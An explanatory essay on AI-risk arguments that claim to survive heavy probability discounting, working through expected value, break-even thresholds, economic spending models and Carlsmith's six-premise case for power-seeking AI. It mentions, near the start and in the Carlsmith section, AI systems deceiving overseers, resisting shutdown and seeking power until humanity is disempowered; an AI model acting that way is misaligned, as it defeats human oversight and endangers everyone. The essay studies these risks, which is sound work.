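# "Even if there is only a small chance": AI risk arguments that claim to survive heavy discounting

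## What these arguments say and what is being discounted

Someone making an "even if" argument about artificial intelligence lets a sceptic lower the key probability, often to 1 percent or less, and maintains that the conclusion still follows. These arguments usually concern superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at practically every intellectual task. Many are arguments for caution, such as slowing the technology down, regulating it or spending more on making it safe. Others are arguments for moving quickly, because the same technology might cure diseases and lengthen lives.

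The cautious side is worried about an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists the routes that worry researchers. People with access to powerful AI could design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, an autonomous system could deceive its overseers and resist shutdown, or AI could begin to improve AI faster than humans can understand. There are no past cases from which to estimate the probability of such a catastrophe, so people give personal estimates of the probability that AI will cause one, usually called p(doom). Definitions and deadlines vary, and a p(doom) means little without them.

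### The pattern in use

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal whose work helped to found modern AI, has made this kind of argument. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, quotes him telling the Wall Street Journal that catastrophes such as extinction or the destruction of democracies would be so harmful that running the risk is unacceptable "even if there was only a 1% chance" of them. Bengio also spoke about his children's future with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, and called even a 1 percent chance of something going very badly "not acceptable to me".

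*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, cites Bengio's 2023 estimate of a 20 percent probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". The 1 percent figure is a concession to people who think his estimate is too high.

A more mathematical version circulates among effective altruists, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. *The standard case for delaying AI* sets it out in steps, starting with the claim that reducing existential risk "even by a tiny amount" is worth overwhelmingly more than faster technological progress. This claim rests on how many people could live in the future. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* traces the argument to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to an estimate that the future could hold far more than 10<sup>23</sup> human lives. If the future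 holds 10<sup>23</sup> lives and a policy lowers the chance of extinction by one part in ten trillion (10<sup>-13</sup>), multiplying the two numbers credits the policy with saving 10<sup>10</sup> (ten billion) lives, more than the number of people now alive.

The benefit side has its own versions. On the web forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, writes that "Never developing superintelligence is a fate worse than even a moderate existential risk". The essay's case is that investment keeps AI moving, that momentum once lost would be hard to recover, and that a pause now would therefore probably bring on a long stagnation. Here the concession runs the other way. Instead of cutting the chance of a benefit, wolajacy grants the cautious side a sizeable chance of disaster and still recommends going ahead. (Bostrom himself argues from the life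 expectancy of people now living, in *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, that a considerable risk could be worth taking.)

*Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* is an extreme example of the pattern. Grey goo is a hypothetical runaway swarm of self-copying nanomachines. A superintelligence could speed up work on defences, so the essay considers hurrying to build one first. It admits that this may seem far-fetched, then supposes a probability of only 10<sup>-40</sup> of preventing extinction and saving 10<sup>52</sup> future lives, which gives an expected 10<sup>12</sup> (a trillion) lives saved. Philosophers call it Pascal's mugging when a tiny probability of an enormous payoff seems to compel an absurd choice.

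These arguments have much the same structure. The speaker claims that the stakes on one side of a choice are very large. When a sceptic doubts the probability, the speaker accepts a figure the sceptic might offer, or a lower one. The speaker then multiplies the stakes by that probability, or simply asks the audience to compare the two sides, and says that the recommendation still holds.

Many statements about AI risk claim high stakes without conceding that the probability may be small, so a sceptic who wants to discount them has to supply a probability first. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), the researcher Katja Grace calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule compared to the stakes of underregulating" and attaches no probability to either. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, signed in 2023, says that reducing the risk "should be a global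 priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and it also gives no probability.

### Probability, expected value and two kinds of discounting

A probability in this debate is a degree of belief. Superintelligence will arrive for the first time once at most, so "10 percent" cannot mean that ten arrivals in every hundred end badly. An urn gives the figure a meaning. Suppose Ana may choose between two gambles for the same prize: she wins if it rains on her wedding day, or she wins if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, 10 of them red. If she does not care which gamble she gets, her probability of rain is 10 percent. (Nobody could collect a prize for predicting extinction, so in that case the comparison has to stay hypothetical.)

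Many published figures are conditional probabilities, meaning probabilities of one thing on the supposition that another is true. Say Ben thinks there is a 50 percent chance that somebody builds superintelligence by 2045, a 20 percent chance of catastrophe by that date if somebody does, and no chance of an AI catastrophe otherwise. Then his overall probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(built) × P(catastrophe, given built) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

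Ben can truthfully report 20 percent or 10 percent, and a listener who misses the "if" will think he has changed his mind. The condition is easy to miss in, for example, a 2023 survey that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites. In that survey, 38 percent of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10 percent chance, supposing that AI comes to outperform humans on all tasks.

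Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a dam above a town of 10,000 people has a 1 percent chance of bursting this year and killing everyone. The expected loss is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 lives, even though either everyone dies or nobody does. A repair that halves the risk saves 50 lives in expectation. A town of a million below a dam with a 0.01 percent chance of bursting has the same expected loss, because the stakes are 100 times larger and the probability is 100 times smaller. "Even if" arguments rely on the fact that, when the stakes are large enough, the probability can be heavily discounted and the expected loss will still be large.

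In what follows, "discount" means a sceptical discount, which is a cut that somebody makes to a probability or a value because they doubt the argument for it. If engineers put a dam's risk of failure at 20 percent and the mayor, who thinks they exaggerate, works with 1 percent, the mayor has applied a sceptical discount by a factor of 20. Economists usually use "discounting" to mean giving less weight to a benefit because it comes later. At 3 percent a year, £100 due in twenty years is worth about £55 today, even if the payment is certain. Somebody who also thinks the money has only an even chance of coming makes a separate, sceptical cut, to about £28.

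### Four readings of "1 percent"

The sentence "Even if there is only a 1 percent chance, governments should pause the development of superintelligence" has at least four readings, because the 1 percent could be the chance of different things.

On the most natural reading, the 1 percent is the chance of catastrophe if development goes ahead. It could also be the chance that the argument for danger is sound, which is what people often mean by "I give that argument 1 percent". It could be the chance that the proposed action helps. A pause might do almost nothing about a serious danger if development moves elsewhere or resumes with the problem unsolved. Or it could be the chance of a benefit. If superintelligence has only a 1 percent chance of delivering the cures and wealth its supporters expect, pausing would mean giving up very little.

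An invented example shows how far apart these are. Let a catastrophe cost 1,000 units of value, and let a pause cost 10 units if AI would otherwise have delivered its benefits. Before any discount the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, the chance that a pause would avert it is 30 percent, and the chance of the benefits is 60 percent. The expected value of pausing is then

0.20 × 0.30 × 1,000 − 0.60 × 10 = 60 − 6 = 54.

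To include the soundness of the argument in the example, we can give the argument a 50 percent chance of being sound, with a 38 percent chance of catastrophe if it is sound and a 2 percent chance if it is not. The overall chance of catastrophe is still 20 percent. We can now put 1 percent in each of the four places in turn.

| What the sceptic sets at 1 percent | Chance of catastrophe | Chance that a pause averts it | Chance of the benefits | Expected value of pausing |
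|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 30% | 60% | +54 |
| The catastrophe | 1% | 30% | 60% | −3 |
| The soundness of the argument | 2.4% | 30% | 60% | about +1 |
| The pause working | 20% | 1% | 60% | −4 |
| The benefits | 20% | 30% | 1% | about +60 |

Other stakes would give other totals, and nothing about real AI policy follows from these. The example does show that discounting one probability leaves the others unchanged. A sceptic who cuts the chance of catastrophe to 1 percent has taken no position on whether a pause would work, so that estimate stays at 30 percent, though it may itself be doubtful. Likewise, cutting the chance of the benefits leaves the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent.

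Only the argument's soundness and the chance of catastrophe are linked, and even there, discounting the first does not reduce the second by as much. If the argument is 99 percent likely to be faulty, the chance of catastrophe falls to 2.4 percent, not 1 percent, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Most of that 2.4 percent comes from the 2 percent chance of disaster that the sceptic would accept without the argument. If the sceptic accepted only 0.1 percent, the total would be about 0.5 percent.

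The small numbers in these arguments refer to different things. Bengio's 1 percent is a chance of catastrophe, though his examples range from extinction to the end of democracies. The "tiny amount" in *The standard case for delaying AI* and the 10<sup>-40</sup> in the grey-goo essay both measure what an action achieves. People tend to switch between these meanings in conversation. When a listener says "I doubt the whole story" and the speaker replies "then call it 1 percent", they may have different quantities in mind.

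### The figures in circulation in 2026

Until recently this was a specialists' topic. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, shows the resignation post with 170 million views within a week. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), publicly backed Coxon. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger on the chance of AI killing all humans, which is a narrower outcome than existential catastrophe: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’* (2026) reports that Hubinger also said no clear solution exists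 for aligning a future superintelligence.

Others have estimated the chances of different outcomes. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of the field, has estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes human extinction, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", as Axios reports. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a figure below 0.01 percent in 2024. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, published estimates in 2023. In September 2026, the month he joined OpenAI's board, he gave no number and spoke only of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as quoted by Chivers (2026) in *Top AI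 pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

Different audiences also interpret the same number differently. Axios observes that inside a laboratory, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas hardly anyone would board an aircraft with those odds. Legislators are now part of the audience. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reports that a growing number of them are calling for regulation after the Anthropic warnings, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence.

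LeCun's and Irving's estimates of p(doom) differ by a factor of more than 5,000, which explains the appeal of an argument that would work even at the low end. In one scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), risky AI is acceptable only if p(doom) is below 0.28 percent. Bengio's 1 percent would be above that threshold, and LeCun's figure would be well below it.

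## How much discounting an argument can bear

Whether a 1 percent chance of catastrophe is worth acting on depends on what the action costs and how much it reduces the risk. Suppose the 10,000 people in the town below the dam value each life at £2 million, so that a burst that killed them all would cost £20 billion. A repair that halves the 1 percent chance of a burst then has an expected benefit of 0.01 × 0.5 × £20 billion = £100 million, and the town should pay for it if it costs less than that.

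In general, let p be the probability of disaster if nobody acts, e the fraction of that probability which an action removes, L the loss if the disaster happens, and C the cost of the action. The action lowers the probability of disaster from p to p(1 − e). That is a fall of pe, so the expected loss falls by peL. Going by expected value, people should act when

peL > C.

Dividing both sides by eL gives the break-even probability, the value of p at which the benefit exactly equals the cost:

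break-even probability = C / (eL).

If the repair costs £20 million, its break-even probability is £20 million / (0.5 × £20 billion) = 0.002, or 0.2 percent. The safety margin of the argument is the largest factor by which somebody can cut the expected benefit before the conclusion fails:

safety margin = peL / C.

For the repair, this is £100 million / £20 million = 5. A mayor should still pay if she thinks the engineers have exaggerated the risk by a factor of four, but not if she thinks the factor is six.

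Doubts about an argument compound, so it can survive each one separately and still fail when they are combined. Suppose the mayor thinks a burst is half as likely as the engineers believe, and that the repair would work only a third as well. The repair would still be worth making under either doubt alone, but together they divide its expected benefit by six, and it is no longer worth making. Someone who tests an argument by cutting one number at a time, and restoring it before cutting the next, will overestimate how much discounting the argument can bear.

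### Gowers's eight million lives

In the summer of 2026 the Toronto mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal and announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. By September he had co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Timothy Gowers, an earlier Fields medallist, agreed to sit on its advisory panel. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) supports the venture with a short calculation. He writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, that is surely worth doing, because the expected number of lives saved is over eight million.

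An expected saving of 8 million lives (0.001 × 8 billion people) requires cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 10 percent to 9.9 percent. If the mathematicians instead removed 0.1 percent of a 10 percent risk, the cut would be 0.01 percentage points and the expected saving would be 800,000 lives.

Gowers does not give a cost or a probability that the mathematicians will succeed. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the philanthropic funder approved an initial grant of $10 million for the institute. According to *Our Top Charities*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, mosquito nets saved a life for about $5,500 on average between 2022 and 2024. At that price, $10 million spent on nets would save about 1,800 people.

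Let q be the probability that the institute achieves the cut. It saves q × 8 million lives in expectation, so it matches the nets when q = 1,800 / 8 million, or about 0.023 percent (one chance in 4,400). A sceptic who gives the institute only a 1 percent chance would still expect it to save 80,000 lives on average, about 44 times as many as the nets.

That is an enormous margin, but most of it comes from assuming the "if" in Gowers's sentence. Cutting the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would be an astonishing achievement for one institute, and nobody has shown that its chance of doing so is one in a hundred rather than one in ten thousand. The institute has no track record yet, as Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reports that its first full research semester starts in January 2027. The cost is also only a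 first instalment. If the total reaches $100 million, the break-even value of q rises to about 0.23 percent, which still leaves out the value of whatever else the mathematicians would have done with their time.

Holding the 0.1 points fixed raises a subtler problem, because the figure is a value of pe and so already depends on p. If the risk is 10 percent, a cut of 0.1 points means that mathematicians remove a hundredth of it, but if the risk is 1 percent, they have to remove a tenth. On Yann LeCun's figure of less than 0.01 percent, even eliminating the risk would not lower it by 0.1 points. A sceptic who lowers p therefore has to lower the eight million as well, unless there is some reason to think that smaller risks are easier to remove.

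### A research grant and a worldwide halt

According to Gowers, Tsimerman readily admits that an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more for safety than his own field can, especially in the short term. In the formula, the treaty has a higher e but also a much higher C, because slowing AI down delays whatever good AI would have done.

Invented numbers can illustrate the effect on the threshold. Suppose a worldwide halt would remove half the risk of extinction, but would delay medicine and so lead to 20 million deaths, or 100 million on a more pessimistic estimate. Suppose also that the money for the research grant could have bought nets that would have saved 1,800 lives, and that the grant would remove either a thousandth or a millionth of the risk.

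| Action | Cost in lives | Share of the risk removed | Break-even probability | Safety margin if p is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant, fairly effective | 1,800 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.023% | 44 |
| Grant, barely effective | 1,800 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 23% | 0.04 |
| Halt, moderate cost | 20 million | 1 in 2 | 0.5% | 2 |
| Halt, high cost | 100 million | 1 in 2 | 2.5% | 0.4 |

At a 1 percent risk, the fairly effective grant passes easily, and whether the halt passes depends on which estimate of the losses from delay is used. At 0.1 percent, the grant still passes and the halt fails on either estimate. Even a cheap action can have a high threshold. The barely effective grant needs a 23 percent risk to justify it, because it achieves almost nothing.

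The claim that "even 1 percent is enough" is incomplete until the speaker says what action it is enough to justify. Bengio's remark that a 1 percent chance of catastrophe is unacceptable could support more research, licensing, a pause or a permanent ban, and each needs its own calculation. Critics can just as easily make the same mistake if they show that a 1 percent chance would not justify a halt and treat this as an argument against a $10 million grant.

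### Two economic calculations

Economists and philosophers have run the same kind of test with more careful numbers. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones assumes that somebody will develop advanced AI and asks what share of national income people should spend on making it safer. He begins with a 1 percent chance of extinction, faced once, about ten years from now, if nobody spends anything. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total risk. He values a life at $10 million, similar to the figures US agencies use when they write safety rules and equal to about 180 years of an average American's consumption. He gives no weight to future generations.

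On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The figure is so large because, at $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent and led Americans to give up nearly 4 percent of GDP, though he does not claim this was the right amount.

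The answer moves a good deal when Jones changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, percent of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The risk is 20 years away | 10.2 |
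| One future generation counts, as large as the present one | 29.5 |

None of these changes alone brings spending below 5 percent of GDP, but two modest doubts together have a much larger effect. If the risk is 0.5 percent and money can remove only a quarter of it, Jones's equation gives a best spending level of about 0.6 percent of GDP, even though each of these two assumptions only halves one number.

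Jones also derives the point at which society should spend nothing. In his starting case, eliminating the removable risk would be worth about 60 percent of a year's GDP. He multiplies this by 5, his measure of how effective ten years of spending would be, and gets 3. The first dollar is worth spending as long as the product is above 1, so the case for spending anything can be discounted by a factor of 3 before it fails (about 4.2 without an approximation Jones uses). If money were five times less effective, or the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the best amount would be zero.

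In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones says that people would take economically large action "Even if the probability is 1%" (Gilson 2026). His model supports this, but 1 percent is the model's starting assumption, so a sceptic who accepts that figure has not yet discounted the argument. With the other assumptions unchanged, the break-even risk is roughly a quarter of one percent.

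Because he does not know the right values, Jones also ran ten million simulations. He drew the risk from between 0 and 2 percent and varied how much of it money can remove, how effective the spending is, the value of life and the time available. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP, which for the United States is more than $310 billion a year, in 65 percent of the runs, and zero in 33 percent. But a government does not know which run matches its situation and has to choose one budget for all of them. The average of the best budgets may not be the best budget under uncertainty, so the 8.1 percent is better read as a sign of scale than as a recommended budget.

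In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley apply a standard US government cost-benefit test to a specific list of policies. They consider nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over a century: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Assuming that these risks are independent and spread evenly over time, they get a combined risk of about 1.85 percent per decade.

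Their package includes research on AI safety, prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network to watch for new pathogens and several arms-control measures. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit then follows in a few steps:

- At least five-ninths of the world's people would die in such a catastrophe, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
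- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million a life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- The benefit comes at the end of the decade, and reducing it by 7 percent a year for the delay leaves $646 billion.

The last step is discounting in the economist's sense, not the sceptic's. The safety margin is thin, at about 1.6 ($646 billion / $400 billion). This version of the argument fails for a sceptic who halves Ord's figures and thinks the package would remove the same fraction of the smaller risk.

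Shulman and Thornley chose cautious inputs. Their own best guess is that the package would lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent yearly discount, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost, so they would still exceed it if the risk were ten times smaller. The best guess also assumes that $400 billion would remove 27 percent of the combined risk from nuclear war, pandemics and AI (0.5 of 1.85 percentage points). For the cautious figure of 0.1 points, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to picture a huge set of worlds like ours and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the claim easier to grasp but doesn't give much evidence for it.

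AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the spending. Judged separately on the cautious values, that part would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about one chance in 65,000. The case for the pandemic measures hardly depends on an estimate of extinction risk. One cited estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at about $16 trillion. At that cost, spending up to $32 billion a year would be worthwhile if it cut the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points. Pandemics of that size have happened about once a century, so a sceptic can check the risk against the historical record.

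The test also depends on whose losses count. Shulman and Thornley describe a possible $1 trillion programme that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious numbers, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but worth the money for a group of countries that shared the bill. L includes more people when the group pays, while p and e stay the same.

Both calculations concern spending, and neither shows that governments should stop AI development. Jones assumes that it goes ahead. Shulman and Thornley mention that governments could slow down risky technologies by paying researchers to work on something else, but they give this as an example of a policy that would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They add that very cautious regulation might deprive those people of cures and other improvements. They think a government that put future generations first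 might accept such sacrifices, but voters would not.

### The chance of making a difference

The calculations so far start from broadly similar risks, but the cost of reducing those risks by the same amount varies by a factor of a million. In Jones's starting case, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would cost about a third of a year's US GDP, or around $10 trillion. Shulman and Thornley expect a cut of that size to cost less than $400 billion, although theirs is across three kinds of catastrophe. In Gowers's example, it would cost $10 million if the institute succeeded and needed no more money.

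Arguments about AI risk tend to focus on p(doom), and people rarely ask what fraction of it a given project would remove. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, thinks this has misled both sides of a familiar exchange, in which one person says that working on AI safety is a Pascal's mugging and another replies that it cannot be, because p(doom) is high.

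Thornley answers with a story in which God will flip a coin at the end of time, sending everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land heads in return for your wallet. You are almost certain that the stranger is lying, but the result will affect an astronomical number of people. When you object that this is a Pascal's mugging, the stranger replies that the chance of everyone going to hell is 50 percent. That is no reason to hand over the wallet. The decision depends on the chance that giving up the wallet would prevent that outcome, which is minute, rather than on the chance of the outcome itself.

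In the notation used here, the stranger answered a worry about e by quoting p. The reply "p(doom) is high" needs the further premise that, if the risk is high, the person asked to act has a decent chance of averting it. The discussion under Thornley's essay distinguishes a government or the world as a whole, for which this premise is fairly safe, from one person considering a change of career, for whom it is much too doubtful to leave unstated.

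Thornley still thinks that individuals have a high enough chance. He argues that the future of AI is unsettled and that you are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies, so you can influence someone who influences someone who influences them. This puts the odds far above the stranger's, but it doesn't give us a number. Almost everyone is within a few acquaintances of a president, but most people have never changed a president's mind, and influence presumably weakens at each step.

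A commenter on the essay offers what seems to me a better reason, that small contributions can add up. Suppose 10,000 people together lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. On average, each accounts for a one-in-a-million reduction, which saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If a worry kept all of them from taking part, the whole reduction would be lost. The average may overstate what the next person to join would add, since earlier recruits probably took the most useful jobs and someone else might have filled the vacancy anyway.

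Lewis (2023) points out in "Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian" that we routinely prevent, mitigate or insure against risks of about one in a million, and concludes that equally probable risks should not raise worries about Pascal's mugging. Whether to ignore probabilities below some lower threshold is a question about decision rules. The comparison shows that acting on a one-in-a-million chance is not absurd, but a researcher's chance of averting extinction is still harder to estimate than the risks insurers cover, because insurers can count past accidents and there is no comparable record of researchers averting extinction.

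A heavy enough discount on e can reduce even a very large stake to an ordinary one. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, a rough calculation from April 2026, assumes in its most pessimistic version that 10,000 researchers working for 20 years have a 1 percent chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 1 percent. Counting only people now alive, and assuming that extinction would come in 30 years, a year of one researcher's work saves about 40 years of life, or roughly one person. On these assumptions, the work does slightly less good than giving £3,000 a year to an effective charity, which the essay credits with saving 1.2 lives.

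Even this estimate is less pessimistic than it looks. The calculation multiplies the years of life at stake by 1 percent twice, once for the chance that the research succeeds and once for the size of the cut, but not by the probability of extinction. The "1 percent decrease" must therefore be a full percentage point. If the researchers instead removed 1 percent of a 10 percent risk, a year's work would save a tenth of a life, and the donor would be ahead by a factor of twelve. The essay's middle estimate assumes a 50 percent chance of a 5 percent cut and comes to a million years of life per year of work. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 25,000, mostly because of e.

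### Actions that could raise the risk

Real projects can backfire, but so far e has been a number between 0 and 1, so the worst an action could do was nothing. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a student's estimate from 2026, found safety careers to be worth millions of dollars a year in donations. The student admitted that nobody has measured how much the research helps, and later withdrew support for the figures after a forecaster found errors in them. One commenter said the biggest omission was the possibility that safety research does net harm, arguing that much past research made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. Another complained that exaggerated reports of progress encourage false hope.

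To allow for this, we can give e a sign. Let a be the chance that the action helps and g the fraction of the risk it then removes. Let b be the chance that it backfires and h the fraction by which it then increases the risk. Then

e = ag − bh,

and the test becomes

p(ag − bh)L > C.

If bh is larger than ag, then e is negative and the action fails even if it is free. Raising the stakes does not help, because a larger L also increases the expected harm. A large enough L can make up for a small e when we know that an action helps but not by how much, but if we do not know whether it helps or hurts, a large L only makes it more important to find out.

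In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, published a model for comparing charitable projects. In most of its simulated histories, a project to reduce existential risk changes nothing, but in some it saves humanity, and in others it causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened. The default settings give AI projects a nontrivial chance of backfiring. When the model allowed for a long future, its estimate of a project's value switched between positive and negative from one run to the next, even when each run simulated 150,000 histories. The average became stable only after billions of simulated histories.

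A commenter on the student's estimate quotes the model's defaults for a small AI safety project, which are a 96.4 percent chance of no effect and a 70 percent chance that any effect is good. That makes a about 2.5 percent and b about 1.1 percent. If a bad outcome is as large as a good one, counting it reduces the expected benefit by 43 percent, and most "even if" arguments could still hold after that reduction. If a bad outcome is more than two and a third times as large, the project does more harm than good. I know of no measurement that would settle which of these is closer to the truth. The essay that valued a year of research at one life says that some people's work is probably harmful, and that everyone seems to disagree about which people's work that is.

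For a treaty, too, e can be positive or negative. A treaty might slow the most careful developers and let others take the lead, in which case bh could be large. That possibility is only a reason to estimate b and h, and opponents of a treaty cannot just assert that bh is greater than ag.

### What a valid argument has to include

Expected value can support an "even if" conclusion when the speaker has discounted every factor that is seriously in doubt, counted the ways the action might have the opposite of its intended effect, and compared it with the best other use of the same resources. Tsimerman's institute is a convenient test case, again with invented probabilities.

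If Gowers's figure of eight million lives assumes a 10 percent risk of extinction, a sceptic who puts the risk at 1 percent, and thinks the institute would remove the same fraction of it, would reduce the figure to 800,000. If the institute has a 1 percent chance of success, the figure falls to 8,000. If there is also a 0.4 percent chance that it raises the risk by as much as it hoped to lower it, the net benefit is 4,800 lives. That is still about 2.7 times the 1,800 lives the nets would save, even though the discounts have removed more than 99.9 percent of the original benefit.

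If the sceptic now lowers the chance of success from 1 percent to 0.5 percent and leaves the chance of backfire unchanged, the net benefit drops to 800 lives, fewer than the nets would save. Halving one guess divides the benefit by six because success and failure were nearly in balance. The safety margin shows roughly how much an argument's estimated benefit can be discounted, but it gives little protection against doubt about whether the work helps or harms.

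The comparison with nets also makes the grant look better than it should if a better AI project lacks funding. Between two projects that protect the same people from the same danger, p and L appear on both sides and cancel out, so the choice depends only on how much risk each removes per dollar. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant for alignment research, with $108 million guaranteed and $52 million dependent on hiring and computing needs. The full sum is sixteen times the first grant to Tsimerman's institute, so Resolution has to remove sixteen times as much risk to be equally good value, whether the risk is 50 percent or 1 percent.

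People's time may be scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety and related work in 2026 but still turns down good proposals. It says that its main constraint is staff time and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. For a mathematician who joins the institute, C is therefore the value of the best other thing they could do, which might be teaching, research elsewhere or, if Tsimerman is right about treaties, helping to get one.

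## Arguments in which every step must hold

The calculations so far have treated the probability of disaster as a single number. People who publish such a number often reach it by splitting the disaster into steps, giving each step a probability and multiplying the probabilities together. Such an argument is conjunctive, meaning that its conclusion depends on every step holding. A sceptic can therefore discount several of the steps, and the discounts multiply too.

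### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a long report that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith estimates the probability that by 2070 humans permanently lose power to AI systems they can no longer control, and that this loss is an existential catastrophe. He leaves out other dangers, such as people using AI against each other.

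He calls the systems he has in mind APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They make and carry out plans to pursue objectives, and they model the world well enough to represent what power over humans would make possible.

| Premise (all by 2070) | Probability, given the premises above it | Running product |
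|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
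| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Every figure after the first is conditional on the earlier premises, so the 40 percent for premise 5 applies only if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage.

The 65 percent for premise 1 comes from Carlsmith's general forecast of AI progress. On premise 2, he expects planning and strategic awareness to help with many of the jobs people want AI to do. He has 20 percent doubt, mostly because collections of specialised systems might do those jobs instead.

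Premise 3 compares the difficulty of building a safe AI system with that of building one that merely looks safe. The second may be easier because developers train AI by searching for systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, which gives them no direct control over the objectives a system ends up with. Carlsmith gives the premise a probability of only 40 percent because training hard against visible power-seeking might do much to prevent it, because ordinary tests should expose many faults, and because a developer who released something dangerous would face lawsuits, regulation and public anger.

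For premise 4, he expects smaller failures to give people some warning but doubts that every developer would be careful enough to heed it. For premise 5, he points out that a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of humanity losing control of its future. He admits he has not thought very much about premise 6.

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5 percent, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for disasters that do not fit all the premises. He warns that the numbers are unstable. His own central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood, and using low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, without restating the six figures.

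Raising the probabilities of the first five premises to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 percent, an increase of no more than 12 points each, would double the product to 10.4 percent.

### Discounting one premise, or all six

Halving the probability of any one of Carlsmith's premises halves the product, to about 2.6 percent. Halving all six divides it by 64, to about 0.08 percent. In the economist Charles Jones's model, spending on AI safety was worthwhile down to a risk of roughly a quarter of one percent. By that threshold, Carlsmith's argument survives if a sceptic halves four of the probabilities, which leaves 0.32 percent, but not five. The comparison is loose because Jones's model concerns extinction about ten years away.

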